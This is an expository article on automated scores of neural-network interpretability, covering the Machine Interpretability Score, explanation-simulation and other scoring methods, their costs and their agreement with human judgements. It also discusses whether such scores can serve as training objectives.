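# Fast automated interpretability scores as a research tool and as a training objective

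## The case for a cheap interpretability score

An automated interpretability score is a number, computed without human judges, that estimates how well people could understand one part of a neural network. Researchers have two uses in mind for a score that takes almost no compute. They could test ideas about what makes networks understandable on far more networks than people could ever inspect. They might also use the score as a training target to make networks easier to understand, though the score would have to meet a much higher standard for training than for testing.

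### Units, activations and training

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier, for example, turns the pixel values of a photograph into a probability for each category of object. The network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable constants called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a fixed non-linear function.

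Training sets the weights. A programmer picks a loss, a single number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the desired ones, and then runs gradient descent. The computer works out how steeply the loss $L$ changes with each weight $w$ and moves the weight a small step downhill,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. After many thousands of steps the network classifies well. An ordinary loss rewards correct answers and nothing else, so the arithmetic behind the answers can take any form, including forms that no person can follow.

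Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to understand how a neural network computes its outputs by studying its parts. The part being studied is called a unit. It may be a single neuron, a channel (one filter of an image network, with its output usually averaged over all positions in the image), or a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted sum of several neurons. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. To find out what a unit does, researchers mostly look at the inputs that activate it strongly.

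Some neurons are easy to interpret. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different angle. But the same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, whereas a monosemantic unit responds to one coherent concept. Polysemantic units also make connections hard to read, since a link between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 links between concepts. Olah and colleagues attributed the mixing to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading features over many neurons. They hoped either to "unfold" networks into pure features or to train networks without polysemantic neurons.

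A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active units out of many, in the hope that each unit stands for one concept. This gives researchers many more units to interpret. A single SAE can have millions, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, judged it infeasible to interpret each one by hand.

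### The human matching task

Measuring whether someone understands a unit requires a test that they can fail. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) used one in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, and later work on image models adopted it. In the later version, experimenters run a large collection of photographs through the network and rank them by how strongly they activate the chosen unit. A participant sees nine reference images from the top of the ranking on one side of the screen and nine from the bottom on the other. Between them are two new images, called queries, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly. The participant tries to pick the one that activates it strongly. Guessing gives 50% correct.

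The participant does not have to name a concept or know that a neural network is involved. The test measures prediction. A person who has grasped what the top images share can tell how the unit will react to a new image. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats human interpretability in much the same way. One of its measures is the probability that people predict a model's behaviour correctly with an explanation, minus the probability that they do so without it. In the matching task, the 50% chance level roughly takes the place of the second probability.

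The reference images can be synthetic instead of photographs. In feature visualisation, a computer starts from random noise and uses gradient steps to adjust the pixels until the image strongly activates the unit. In the workshop paper *Natural Images Are More Informative for Interpreting CNN Activations* (2020), participants chose correctly 92% of the time with natural images and 82% of the time with synthetic ones. There was good reason to expect synthetic images to explain more, because a photograph that activates a feather detector probably shows a whole bird, including its beak and the sky, and the viewer has to guess which of these matters to the unit.

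### What the 2023 study found, and what it cost

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the matching task to test whether larger models are easier to understand. This was plausible because a network with more units could give each feature its own unit, and models trained on more data make decisions more like those of people. The nine image models in the study ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images.

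The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model for the main comparison. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each did 40 real trials and five obvious ones meant to catch inattentive workers. Each combination of model and condition had 63 workers, so every unit received 30 answers. The whole study covered 767 units and collected 133,310 responses, of which 76,000 passed every quality check.

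Scale did not make the models easier to understand. With natural reference images, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, by then almost a decade old, and the most recent designs (ConvNeXt and the vision transformer) were slightly harder. The models' classification accuracy ranged from about 60% to about 85% and was unrelated to how well people understood their units from natural images.

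Even the 80% overstates how interpretable the models are, because the queries were the most extreme images in the collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the models with queries from the 99th percentile of activation, which is still very strong. Performance fell sharply, and with synthetic references it fell nearly to chance. The units that people found easy at first did not reliably stay easy. So a good result on the standard task shows that people can recognise what a unit does at its peak, but not that they understand its behaviour as a whole.

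They concluded that understandable units will not arise as a by-product of better models. Somebody would have to optimise for them, and the cost of human testing made that impractical. They therefore released the responses as a dataset, ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI), so that others could look for a computable quantity that predicts the human results. Each entry includes the participant's choice, confidence and reaction time. They also tried two simple candidates: how tightly a unit's activation concentrates in one spot of the image, and how rarely the unit activates. Neither was reliably related to how well people did.

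The bill for the study was at least 12,000 dollars, according to Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Divided by 767 units, that is about 16 dollars a unit. The 2024 paper introduced the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), for which an image-similarity model does the matching task in place of the participants, and applied it to more than 70 million units from 835 models. At the human rate the same job would have cost

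$$70{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{12{,}000}{767} \approx 1.1 \text{ billion dollars},$$

which agrees with their own figure of more than one billion.

Sixteen dollars a unit is on the high side, though. The 2023 paper estimated that GoogLeNet, which has roughly 7,000 units, would cost about 25,000 dollars, or less than four dollars a unit. Most of the difference comes from the number of answers per unit. The study collected 76,000 valid responses, an average of 99 per unit, because it tested both kinds of reference image and several levels of difficulty. The GoogLeNet estimate allows for about 30. At the lower rate, 70 million units would still cost around 250 million dollars. They would also take close to ten million hours of work, assuming the pace implied by the study's pay of 2.79 dollars a session at 15 dollars an hour.

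### The argument in five premises

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel argue that human evaluation is slow and expensive, so new hypotheses take longer to check. They say a machine measure would speed up that work and also let people build more interpretable networks, since "what we can measure at scale, we can optimize". Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

1. Human judgement limits the pace of interpretability research.
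2. A machine score tracks human judgement.
3. A cheap score allows many more tests than human judges could carry out.
4. What researchers can measure at scale, they can optimise.
5. The score still tracks human understanding while it is being optimised.

The costs above support the first premise, but they come from one way of running a human study, and cheaper ones exist. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked raters to mark which images show the concept in a neuron's written description. The description's score is the correlation between those marks and the neuron's activations over the entire image collection. Having three raters mark every image would cost about 600 dollars for one description of one neuron. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample of images will often contain no example. They instead sampled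 mainly the images likely to affect the correlation and corrected for the uneven sampling afterwards, which cut the cost about 30-fold. A statistical method for combining the answers of error-prone raters cut it by another factor of five, bringing the cost of the whole study down from 108,000 dollars to 720.

The reduced price seriously weakens the premise for studies of a few hundred units. It weakens it less for studies of millions, because each description still costs about four dollars. Part of the saving also comes from automation, since SigLIP, an image-and-text model, predicts which images show the concept, and its predictions determine which images people see.

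The second premise needs evidence for each score separately. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) reports that machine-based measures of interpretability did not reflect what mattered to human participants. The MIS did much better, correlating closely with the human answers in IMI, but that result does not validate other scores. Human answers are also imperfect. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that their raters made errors about 13% of the time, even on neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard". In addition, a score like the MIS is only a proxy for how well people understand a unit. It estimates how they would do on the matching task, which itself tests only part of that understanding.

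There is little to dispute in the third premise. Seventy million units is more than 90,000 times as many as 767. Researchers had the same reason to automate their work on language models. In 2023 OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, with machine-written explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, and code for scoring the explanations. Even machine scoring was at first too expensive for large SAEs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that a later system from the research group EleutherAI cut the cost roughly 150-fold, partly by replacing a commercial model with open ones.

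These three premises are enough for testing hypotheses. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether wider layers have more understandable units, as the idea of superposition would suggest. The researcher computes the score for every unit in existing networks and compares wide layers with narrow ones. This doesn't change the networks, so the result doesn't depend on whether anyone can optimise the score or what would happen to it if they did. Averaging over thousands of units removes most of the noise in the score, but not a bias that varies with the thing under study. If the score overrated units in wide layers, for example, the comparison would give the wrong answer however many units it included. The second premise would then be false, and a human study of a modest number of units from both kinds of layer could reveal this.

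The case for using the score in training rests on the same three premises, but the first matters more here. By the estimate for GoogLeNet, asking people about every unit once costs $25,000, so asking again after each of 100 passes through the training data would cost $2.5 million. Gradient descent would cost even more because it needs a new measurement at every step, and each pass has many steps.

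The fourth premise then covers two rather different activities. In selection, people choose among finished units, models or methods by their score. OpenAI reported a result of this sort: explanation scores improved when the explained model was trained with different activation functions, the fixed non-linear functions inside each layer. Selection requires only that someone can compute the score for each candidate. Gradient optimisation changes the weights themselves to raise the score. In its simplest form the programmer adds the score $S$ to the training loss,

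$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda S,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much task performance to give up for a higher score. For this to work the score must have a usable slope with respect to the weights, and being cheap does not guarantee one. The MIS depends on which images rank highest and lowest for a unit. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the ranking as it was, so the score does not move at all and gradient descent has nothing to follow. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel accordingly listed a differentiable approximation, one with a slope, among the things still to be found. The ambition itself has spread beyond their group: *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) offers easily computed measures of a unit's clarity and polysemanticity as a way to "rate and improve" interpretability.

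The slogan about measuring and optimising omits the fifth premise, that a network trained to score higher will be easier to understand. A researcher can doubt this while accepting that the score is fast to compute, accurate on existing networks and easy to optimise. The correlation with human answers comes from networks whose training never involved the score, where units usually score well by responding to something people can recognise. Gradient descent will make any change to the weights that raises the score, whether or not people would find the result clearer, and a measure that becomes a target tends to lose its value as a measure (Goodhart's law). More correlations from ordinary networks cannot settle the matter, however strong they are, so researchers have to train a network to raise the score and then test with people how understandable its units are.

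## How automated scores are computed

Automated scoring uses the same idea as the human matching task, that someone who understands a unit can predict what activates it, but a machine makes the predictions. For image models, the machine usually compares pictures. For language models, it usually works from a written description of the unit and predicts which texts activate it, so an understandable unit can score low if its description is poor.

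### The Machine Interpretability Score

To compute the MIS, Zimmermann and colleagues run the roughly 1.3 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, through the network and rank them by how strongly they activate the unit. They keep the top 200 and the bottom 200. In each group, the 180 most extreme images become references and the other 20 become queries. They form 20 tasks, each with nine positive references $E^+$, nine negative references $E^-$, a positive query $q^+$ and a negative query $q^-$. They distribute the references so that every task gets a similar mix of activation levels. The queries are slightly less extreme than the references but still come from the top and bottom 0.02% of the collection.

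DreamSim, an image-similarity model, then takes the participant's place. It passes an image $x$ through several pretrained vision networks and returns a list of numbers $\phi(x)$. Its makers fine-tuned those networks to match people's judgements of which pictures look alike. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists,

$$f(x, y) = \frac{\phi(x) \cdot \phi(y)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert \, \lVert \phi(y) \rVert},$$

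which lies between −1 and 1 and equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The similarity of a query to a set of references is the average over the nine images in the set:

$$s(q, E) = \frac{1}{9} \sum_{e \in E} f(q, e).$$

Take a task in which the positive query has a mean similarity of 0.60 to the positive references and 0.30 to the negative ones. It leans towards the positive set by 0.30. The negative query has mean similarities of 0.35 and 0.50, so its lean is −0.15. The difference between the leans is

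$$D = \big[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-)\big] - \big[s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)\big] = 0.30 - (-0.15) = 0.45.$$

If $D$ is above zero, the machine would match the queries correctly. The two subtractions correct for pictures that resemble almost everything. If a query is such a picture, its similarities to both reference sets are higher, and the increase cancels within its own lean. If the positive references are such pictures, both leans rise by the same amount, and the increase cancels in $D$.

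A sigmoid, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$, turns the difference into a probability of choosing correctly. It equals 0.5 at zero, where the machine can only guess, and approaches 1 as $t$ grows. A constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly it does so, and the MIS is the average over the 20 tasks:

$$p = \sigma(\alpha D), \qquad \text{MIS} = \frac{1}{20} \sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i.$$

The published value, $\alpha = 0.16$, cannot be right as printed. Both the workshop version of *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) and the version published at NeurIPS multiply the difference $D$ by 0.16. For the task above, this gives $\sigma(0.072) \approx 0.52$, barely better than a guess. Because cosines lie between −1 and 1, $D$ cannot exceed 4, so the highest possible score is $\sigma(0.16 \times 4)$, or about 0.65. But both versions report an average score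 of 0.99 for the easiest units they tested, and averages of about 0.80 to 0.91 for whole models.

Dividing by 0.16 fits these figures. The task above then scores $\sigma(0.45/0.16) = \sigma(2.81) \approx 0.94$, and a score of 0.99 needs a difference of about 0.74, well within the possible range. So 0.16 must be a divisor, which is equivalent to $\alpha = 6.25$. This inference from the published numbers assumes that the similarities are plain cosines, as the papers describe them. Recomputing the MIS from the printed formula would give every unit a score between 0.35 and 0.65.

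The constant also affects how units rank, because the sigmoid comes before the averaging. Suppose one unit has a difference of 0.30 in all 20 tasks, while another has 0.60 in ten tasks and zero in the rest, so both average 0.30. With 0.16 as a divisor, the first scores 0.87 and the second 0.74, because very easy tasks do not make up for tasks in which the machine does no better than guessing. With 0.16 as a multiplier, both would score 0.51.

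Averaging over references prevents a single near-duplicate from giving a query a high score. An earlier design, in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), compares each query with the unit's nine most activating images and keeps only the highest of the nine similarities. A query with a similarity of 0.9 to one reference and 0.3 to the other eight has a maximum of 0.9 but a mean of 0.37. Averaging also lowers the scores of polysemantic units. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, a query showing a cat will resemble only some of its references, which lowers the mean but leaves the maximum high.

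The MIS still depends on human data, although nobody has to judge the units being scored. DreamSim was trained on human judgements of similarity, and Zimmermann and colleagues set $\alpha$ using 5% of the units (about 38) in IMI, their earlier dataset of human responses. They note that $\alpha$ is the only free parameter, so there is little room to overfit. The choice of similarity model matters more. When they tried LPIPS and DISTS, which use older vision networks, the ranking of whole models hardly changed, but the scores of single units became less accurate.

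A unit's MIS depends on how the unit is explained, so the score changes if synthetic feature visualisations replace the photographs as references. Zimmermann and colleagues exclude from a model's average MIS any unit whose activation varies by less than $10^{-8}$ over all of ImageNet, since it has no behaviour to understand. Most models have few such units, but in 22 of the 835 models they make up more than 5%.

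Almost all the computing goes into a single pass of the images through the network, which gives the activations of every unit at once. DreamSim also processes each image once, and its output is stored. Each task then requires 36 similarities (two queries times 18 references), so the 20 tasks for a unit require 720, each a short calculation on stored numbers. On average, scoring every unit of a model took less than an hour on one graphics processor (GPU). The whole study took about 1,000 GPU hours for 70 million units, or 0.05 seconds per unit. At an assumed rental price of $1 per GPU hour, the computing would cost about $1,000. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that using human participants would cost more than $1 billion.

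### Explain, simulate and compare

Language models pose a different problem, because the inputs that activate a unit are passages of text, and the concept they share may be a word, a topic or a grammatical pattern. The method that OpenAI published in 2023 generates a written description of the concept and then tests that description. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes the three models involved. The subject model contains the neurons under study. OpenAI used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The explainer describes a neuron in words, and the simulator predicts the neuron's activations from that description. OpenAI used GPT-4, a far larger model, as both explainer and simulator.

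The procedure first runs 50,000 text excerpts through the subject model and records the neuron's activation at every token (a word or a piece of a word). The explainer then receives the 20 excerpts with the strongest activations, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short description. OpenAI found that strongly activating excerpts led to better descriptions than random ones.

The simulator then gets the description and some text, without the true activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron activates. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) prompts the simulator for numbers from 0 (no activation) to 10 (very strong activation). *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) instead uses a separate question for each token, and the model rates how well the token fits the description on a ten-level scale, from unrelated to the strongest possible instance. The prediction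 is the average of the levels, weighted by the probability of each, so it can fall between two levels.

The score is usually the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_t$ and the true ones $a_t$ over all tokens $t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar{\hat a}$ are the averages of the true and predicted activations. The correlation is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the true activations, and 0 when the two have no linear relation. It doesn't depend on the scale of either, so a simulator that predicts on a scale of 0 to 10 can score well on a neuron whose activations never exceed 0.3.

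The formula is undefined when either list of numbers is constant, because the denominator is then zero. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which scored units of the image model DINO from written explanations, found such undefined scores. They all came from cases where the predicted and true activations were both zero, and among the model's original units they were more common in earlier layers. If a researcher drops these cases, the averages for different layers no longer cover comparable sets of units.

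Scores also depend on which texts are used for testing. Most neurons activate rarely, so a modest random sample may contain hardly any activations to predict. OpenAI therefore also reported top-and-random scores, which use a mixture of strongly activating excerpts and random ones. These scores are higher and easier to estimate, but they mostly reflect how well an explanation fits the neuron's strongest activations. OpenAI found explanations scoring at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%. It took such a score to mean that the explanation covers most of the neuron's behaviour on the texts that activate it most.

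Sampling also affects which mistakes lower the score. An explanation can be too narrow and miss activations (low recall), or too broad and predict activations that don't occur (low precision). EleutherAI criticises simulation scoring as biased towards recall. For example, a unit might activate on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", while its explanation is the broader "the word stop". If the test sample has 1,000 tokens, with ten activations of equal strength and a single "stop" in some other context, the simulator predicts activations on all eleven uses of "stop", and the correlation with the real activations is 0.95.

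If the sample had contained ten of those other uses, the same explanation would have had a correlation of 0.70. But excerpts selected for activating the unit contain few of them, and random excerpts seldom contain the word at all. Their absence does not raise the score of an explanation that is too narrow. An explanation that mentions only "don't stop", and so misses half of the activations, scores about 0.71 on either sample.

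### Ablation scoring

Correlation measures how well an explanation predicts when a unit activates, not what the activation does inside the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or adding one to a count of sentences. The explanation "activates on full stops" would get a high correlation score in both cases.

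Ablation scoring tests the explanation by intervening in the network. Researchers run the subject model on a text, overwrite the neuron's true activations with the simulated ones and let the computation continue. If the explanation captures what matters about the neuron, the model's predictions for the next token should barely change. For comparison, they overwrite the activations with the neuron's average over all tokens, which removes everything specific about its behaviour. As Atkinson and Feucht give it, the score is

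$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}.$$

In this formula, $m(x)$ is the model's normal output for the text $x$, a probability for every next token at each position. $m(x, n = s(x))$ is the output when the simulated activations $s(x)$ replace the real activations of neuron $n$, and $m(x, n = \mu)$ is the output when the neuron's average activation $\mu$ replaces them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. AvgJSD averages it over the positions in a text, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over texts.

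Suppose that inserting the average shifts the output by 0.05 and inserting the simulation shifts it by 0.02. The score is then $1 - 0.02/0.05 = 0.6$, so the explanation recovers 60% of what was lost by replacing the neuron's activations with their average. The score is 1 for a perfect simulation, 0 for one no better than the average, and negative for one that shifts the output more than the average does. Negative scores can easily occur when the simulation predicts strong activations in the wrong places.

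On top of the work of simulation, the method requires at least three runs of the subject model on every text: one unmodified, one with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulation, and one with them replaced by their average. The two runs with replaced activations have to be repeated for each neuron. The fraction is also unstable for neurons with little influence on the output, since it divides one tiny number by another. OpenAI found that correlation was a reasonable substitute and used it for most of its results. This saves considerable computation, but the score then shows only when the unit is active, although it was meant to show what the unit contributes to the network.

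### Cheaper tests of a written explanation

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes automated scoring as a pipeline in which a language model writes the explanations, another step scores them, and a final step combines the unit scores into one score for the network or SAE. Scoring by simulation takes a lot of compute because it requires a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues, whose system produced the roughly 150-fold saving, proposed five scorers that need less compute.

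The simplest scoring method is detection. The scorer, a language model, receives the explanation and a batch of short texts and predicts which of them activate the unit. It gives one yes-or-no answer per text, so 70 texts of 32 tokens require 70 answers instead of 2,240 numbers, one for each token. EleutherAI adds that the task is closer to what language models ordinarily do, so the prompt needs fewer worked examples, and smaller, faster models give reliable results.

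Fast scoring lets researchers test a wider range of activations. EleutherAI draws five activating texts from each tenth of the activation distribution, plus 20 random texts that do not activate the unit. An explanation that fits only the strongest activations scores badly, since 45 of the 50 activating texts come from below the top tenth. A scorer that labels every text as activating is right 71% of the time. Averaging the accuracy on activating texts and the accuracy on non-activating texts corrects for this imbalance and gives such a scorer 50%.

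Detection is less effective at exposing explanations that are too broad. Twenty random texts will rarely include the word "stop", so the explanation "the word stop" would score almost perfectly for a unit that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Catching the error requires near misses, texts that fit the explanation but don't activate the unit, and someone has to find or write them.

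In fuzzing, the scorer reads texts with some tokens highlighted and judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the unit. The highlights are correct in some texts and wrong in others. Suppose a unit activates on the names of judges and its explanation is "legal text". The explanation does well in detection, because judges' names mostly occur in legal text. It fails in fuzzing, because the scorer can't use it to determine whether the highlight belongs on a judge's name or on the word "hearing". Fuzzing thus recovers much of the token-level detail of simulation but still needs only one answer per text.

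Two of the remaining scorers do without a question altogether. Surprisal scoring measures how much more probable a text $x$ becomes, according to a language model, when the explanation $z$ comes before it:

$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0),$$

where $z_0$ is a fixed, uninformative explanation. A good explanation should raise the probability of activating texts more than that of other texts. Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. An embedding model turns the explanation and every text into lists of numbers, much as DreamSim does with images, and a cosine measures how close they are. The result is the share of pairs, one activating text and one other, in which the activating text is closer to the explanation. This is probably the cheapest of the five, because embedding models are small and the lists for the texts can serve for every unit. On the other hand, it can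 only work for concepts that the embedding model represents. A unit that activates on the second word of each sentence would probably score near chance.

Intervention scoring, like ablation scoring, is based on the unit's effects, but it uses the text that the model produces. Researchers raise the unit's activation while the subject model is writing and give the resulting text to a scorer. The score is the increase in the probability the scorer assigns to the explanation, compared with text written without the intervention. Paulo and colleagues found that this method identifies as interpretable some units that scores based on activating inputs rate as uninterpretable. A unit may activate on a confusing mixture of texts and still have one clear effect, such as making the model write about music.

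It is also possible to turn the test around and have a machine write inputs that should activate the unit. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method of this type by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues, Summarize and Score (SASC). A language model writes texts that fit the explanation, and the researchers run them through the subject model. The score is the unit's average activation on these texts minus its average on unrelated text, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma_f$ of the activation:

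$$\frac{\overline{f(\text{Text}^+)} - \overline{f(\text{Text}^-)}}{\sigma_f}.$$

Broad explanations score poorly on this test. If a language model is asked for sentences with the word "stop", it will write many without "don't" or "won't" before it, and the unit will not activate on those. Narrow explanations score well, because every sentence written for "don't stop" activates the unit and none of them tests "won't stop", which would also activate it. SASC therefore errs in the opposite direction from simulation, and using both gives a better check than either alone. The same approach works when nobody knows in advance what the inputs should look like. SASC only needs something that turns text into a number, and its developers also applied it to scanner recordings of small regions of the human brain, made while people took in language.

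MAIA, a system in which GPT-4V plans and carries out its own experiments on a unit in an image model, was evaluated with a more elaborate version of this test. The evaluation compared explanations from three sources: MAIA, an older method called MILAN, and people. From each explanation, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit strongly and seven for unrelated images. A separate instance of GPT-4 then read one explanation at a time and picked, from all 42 prompts, the seven most likely to activate the unit and the seven least likely. If the explanation is good, images from the first seven should produce high activations and images from the other seven low ones. Pooling the prompts has an advantage over SASC because each explanation is also tested on prompts written from the other two.

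### Scores that need no written explanation

A low score from any of these methods may mean that the unit is hard to understand, that the explainer wrote a bad description, or that the scorer misapplied a good one. In OpenAI's results, average scores for the same neurons rose when a larger model wrote the explanations, and again when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on the neurons' activations on them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* states in its subtitle that pipeline choices dominate the variance of such scores. Two published averages are therefore hard to compare unless the explainer, the scorer and the sampling of texts all match.

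One remedy is to drop the description, as the MIS does for images. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose did the same for language models in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (2025). In their intruder detection, a language model receives several texts that activate the unit and one that does not, and tries to pick out the intruder. With four activating texts and one intruder, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The model has to work out what the activating texts share, but it doesn't have to describe this for another model to interpret. This helps with concepts that are easy to recognise but hard to describe. The score still depends on the language model's ability, so a unit may look uninterpretable only because the model misses a pattern that an expert would see.

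Their other method, example embedding, is close to a text version of the MIS. An embedding model turns texts into lists of numbers, and the computer checks whether a new activating text lies closer to known activating texts than to others. This takes much less compute than intruder detection because it doesn't use a large language model. But it has the same weakness as the MIS, because the score depends entirely on how the embedding model measures similarity. For example, an embedding model trained to match texts by topic will place two passages far apart if they share a grammatical pattern but have unrelated topics.

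Zimmermann and colleagues had named language models as a direction for future work, and Zhou and Klindt (2026) have since applied the MIS to them in *Complete or Sparse*. They also applied it to biological neurons recorded in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a part of the brain involved in recognising objects. They used 100 reference items. Using more references makes the average similarity less dependent on a few odd examples, but it also includes items further down the activation ranking, so scores computed with nine references and with 100 are not directly comparable.

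The result of a comparison can change depending on whether the score relies on verbal explanations. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* used bird photographs to compute two scores for DINO's original units and for the units of an SAE applied to its activations. One was a monosemanticity score, which measures how alike the images that activate a unit are. The other was based on explanations and simulations by a Gemma language model. DINO's original units had the higher monosemanticity score in every layer tested, while the SAE's units had the higher explanation-based score. The two scores therefore support opposite conclusions about whether the SAE helped.

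### Costs and omissions compared

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports usage figures for token-level scoring. Scoring 400 neurons took 4,399 requests with an average of 63.7 questions each, or about 700 questions and 11 requests per neuron. The median request took 1.15 seconds, so with eight requests running in parallel the job would have taken a little over ten minutes. Larger jobs are constrained by the provider's limit of 1,200 requests a minute. At that rate, scoring as many neurons as GPT-2 XL has would take about 47 hours, and scoring an SAE with ten million units would take about two months. Either is feasible once, but repeating it after every change to a network would be much less practical, and scores that reuse stored similarities have a clear advantage there.

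The table leaves out the compute needed to write the explanation, which is part of the total for any score that uses one. This amount is the same for every scorer, so its share of the total grows as scoring takes less compute.

| Score | Input | What the machine predicts | Cost per unit | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIS | The 200 most and 200 least activating images | Which of two images activates the unit more | About 0.05 GPU seconds | Moderate activations; effects on the output |
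| Simulation | Explanation and texts | The activation at each token | Hundreds of predictions by a language model | Effects on the output; most near misses |
| Ablation scoring | Explanation, texts and the subject model | The activation at each token, which then replaces the real one | Simulation plus repeated runs of the subject model | How the activation arises |
| Detection | Explanation and texts | Whether a text activates the unit | One short answer per text | Which token is responsible; most near misses |
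| Fuzzing | Explanation and texts with highlighted tokens | Whether the highlights are correct | One short answer per text | The exact strength of activation; effects on the output |
| Surprisal scoring | Explanation and texts | The text itself, with and without the explanation | Two runs of a language model per text | Which token is responsible; effects on the output |
| Embedding scoring | Explanation and texts | Which texts lie closest to the explanation | Very low once the texts are stored | Patterns that the embedding model does not represent |
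| Intervention scoring | Explanation and text written under intervention | The explanation, from the altered text | New text from the subject model, plus scoring | What activates the unit |
| SASC | Explanation and newly written texts | Texts that will activate the unit | Writing the texts and running the subject model on them | Activations that the explanation misses |
| Intruder detection | Activating texts and one intruder | Which text does not belong | One answer per group of texts | Effects on the output; patterns the language model overlooks |
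| Example embedding | Activating and other texts | Which group a new text belongs to | Very low once the texts are stored | Patterns that the embedding model does not represent |

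## Whether a high score means that a unit is understood

The MIS predicts very accurately how people do on the matching task, but that task tests only one kind of understanding. Scores based on written explanations have been less reliable. Explanations with high scores often predict a unit's activations badly, and SAEs of networks that have learned nothing can score about as well as SAEs of trained networks.

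### How the MIS compares with human answers

The agreement is closest for whole models. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the MIS over the units of each model in IMI and compared it with the average human score, which is the share of correct answers. The Pearson correlation was 0.98 and the rank correlation was 0.94. They had used 5% of the units to set the constant $\alpha$ but no information about how the models ranked, so fitting can't explain the result. However, averages hide errors on single units, and the comparison covers only nine models. The researchers had also tested two of the nine in several settings, for 14 conditions in all. If the 0.98 includes the harder settings, their low scores widen the range and make a high correlation easier to reach.

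Across single units the correlation was 0.80. This rules out the possibility that the MIS only picks up general differences between models, such as their training data. It is also better than it looks, because about 30 people judged each unit. If people have an 80% chance of choosing correctly, the share of correct answers among 30 has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} \approx 0.07.$$

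Zimmermann and colleagues simulated this sampling noise and estimated that it would limit even a perfect score to a correlation of 0.82 with the human scores. Since $0.82^2 \approx 0.67$, about a third of the variance in the human scores is noise, and the MIS accounts for nearly all of the rest. They note that anyone who improves the MIS may need new human data to demonstrate the improvement.

Both correlations concern units that people had already judged. To test predictions made in advance, the researchers computed the MIS for units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that were not in IMI and picked the 42 highest and 42 lowest in each network. The highest averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest averaged 0.63 and 0.59. Then 236 people on Mechanical Turk did the matching task. They did significantly better on the highest-scoring units than on random ones, and on random units than on the lowest-scoring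 ones. Their results were close to the predicted values.

This experiment rules out overfitting to IMI. It is also a fairly severe test of selection, because 42 units are only about 0.6% of GoogLeNet. If the score were noisy, many of the units in the top 0.6% would be there by luck, and people would have done much worse on them than predicted. However, a comparison of extremes can't show whether people would notice the difference between a unit at 0.85 and one at 0.90. The average scores of the 835 models that Zimmermann and colleagues later compared all lie between about 0.80 and 0.91.

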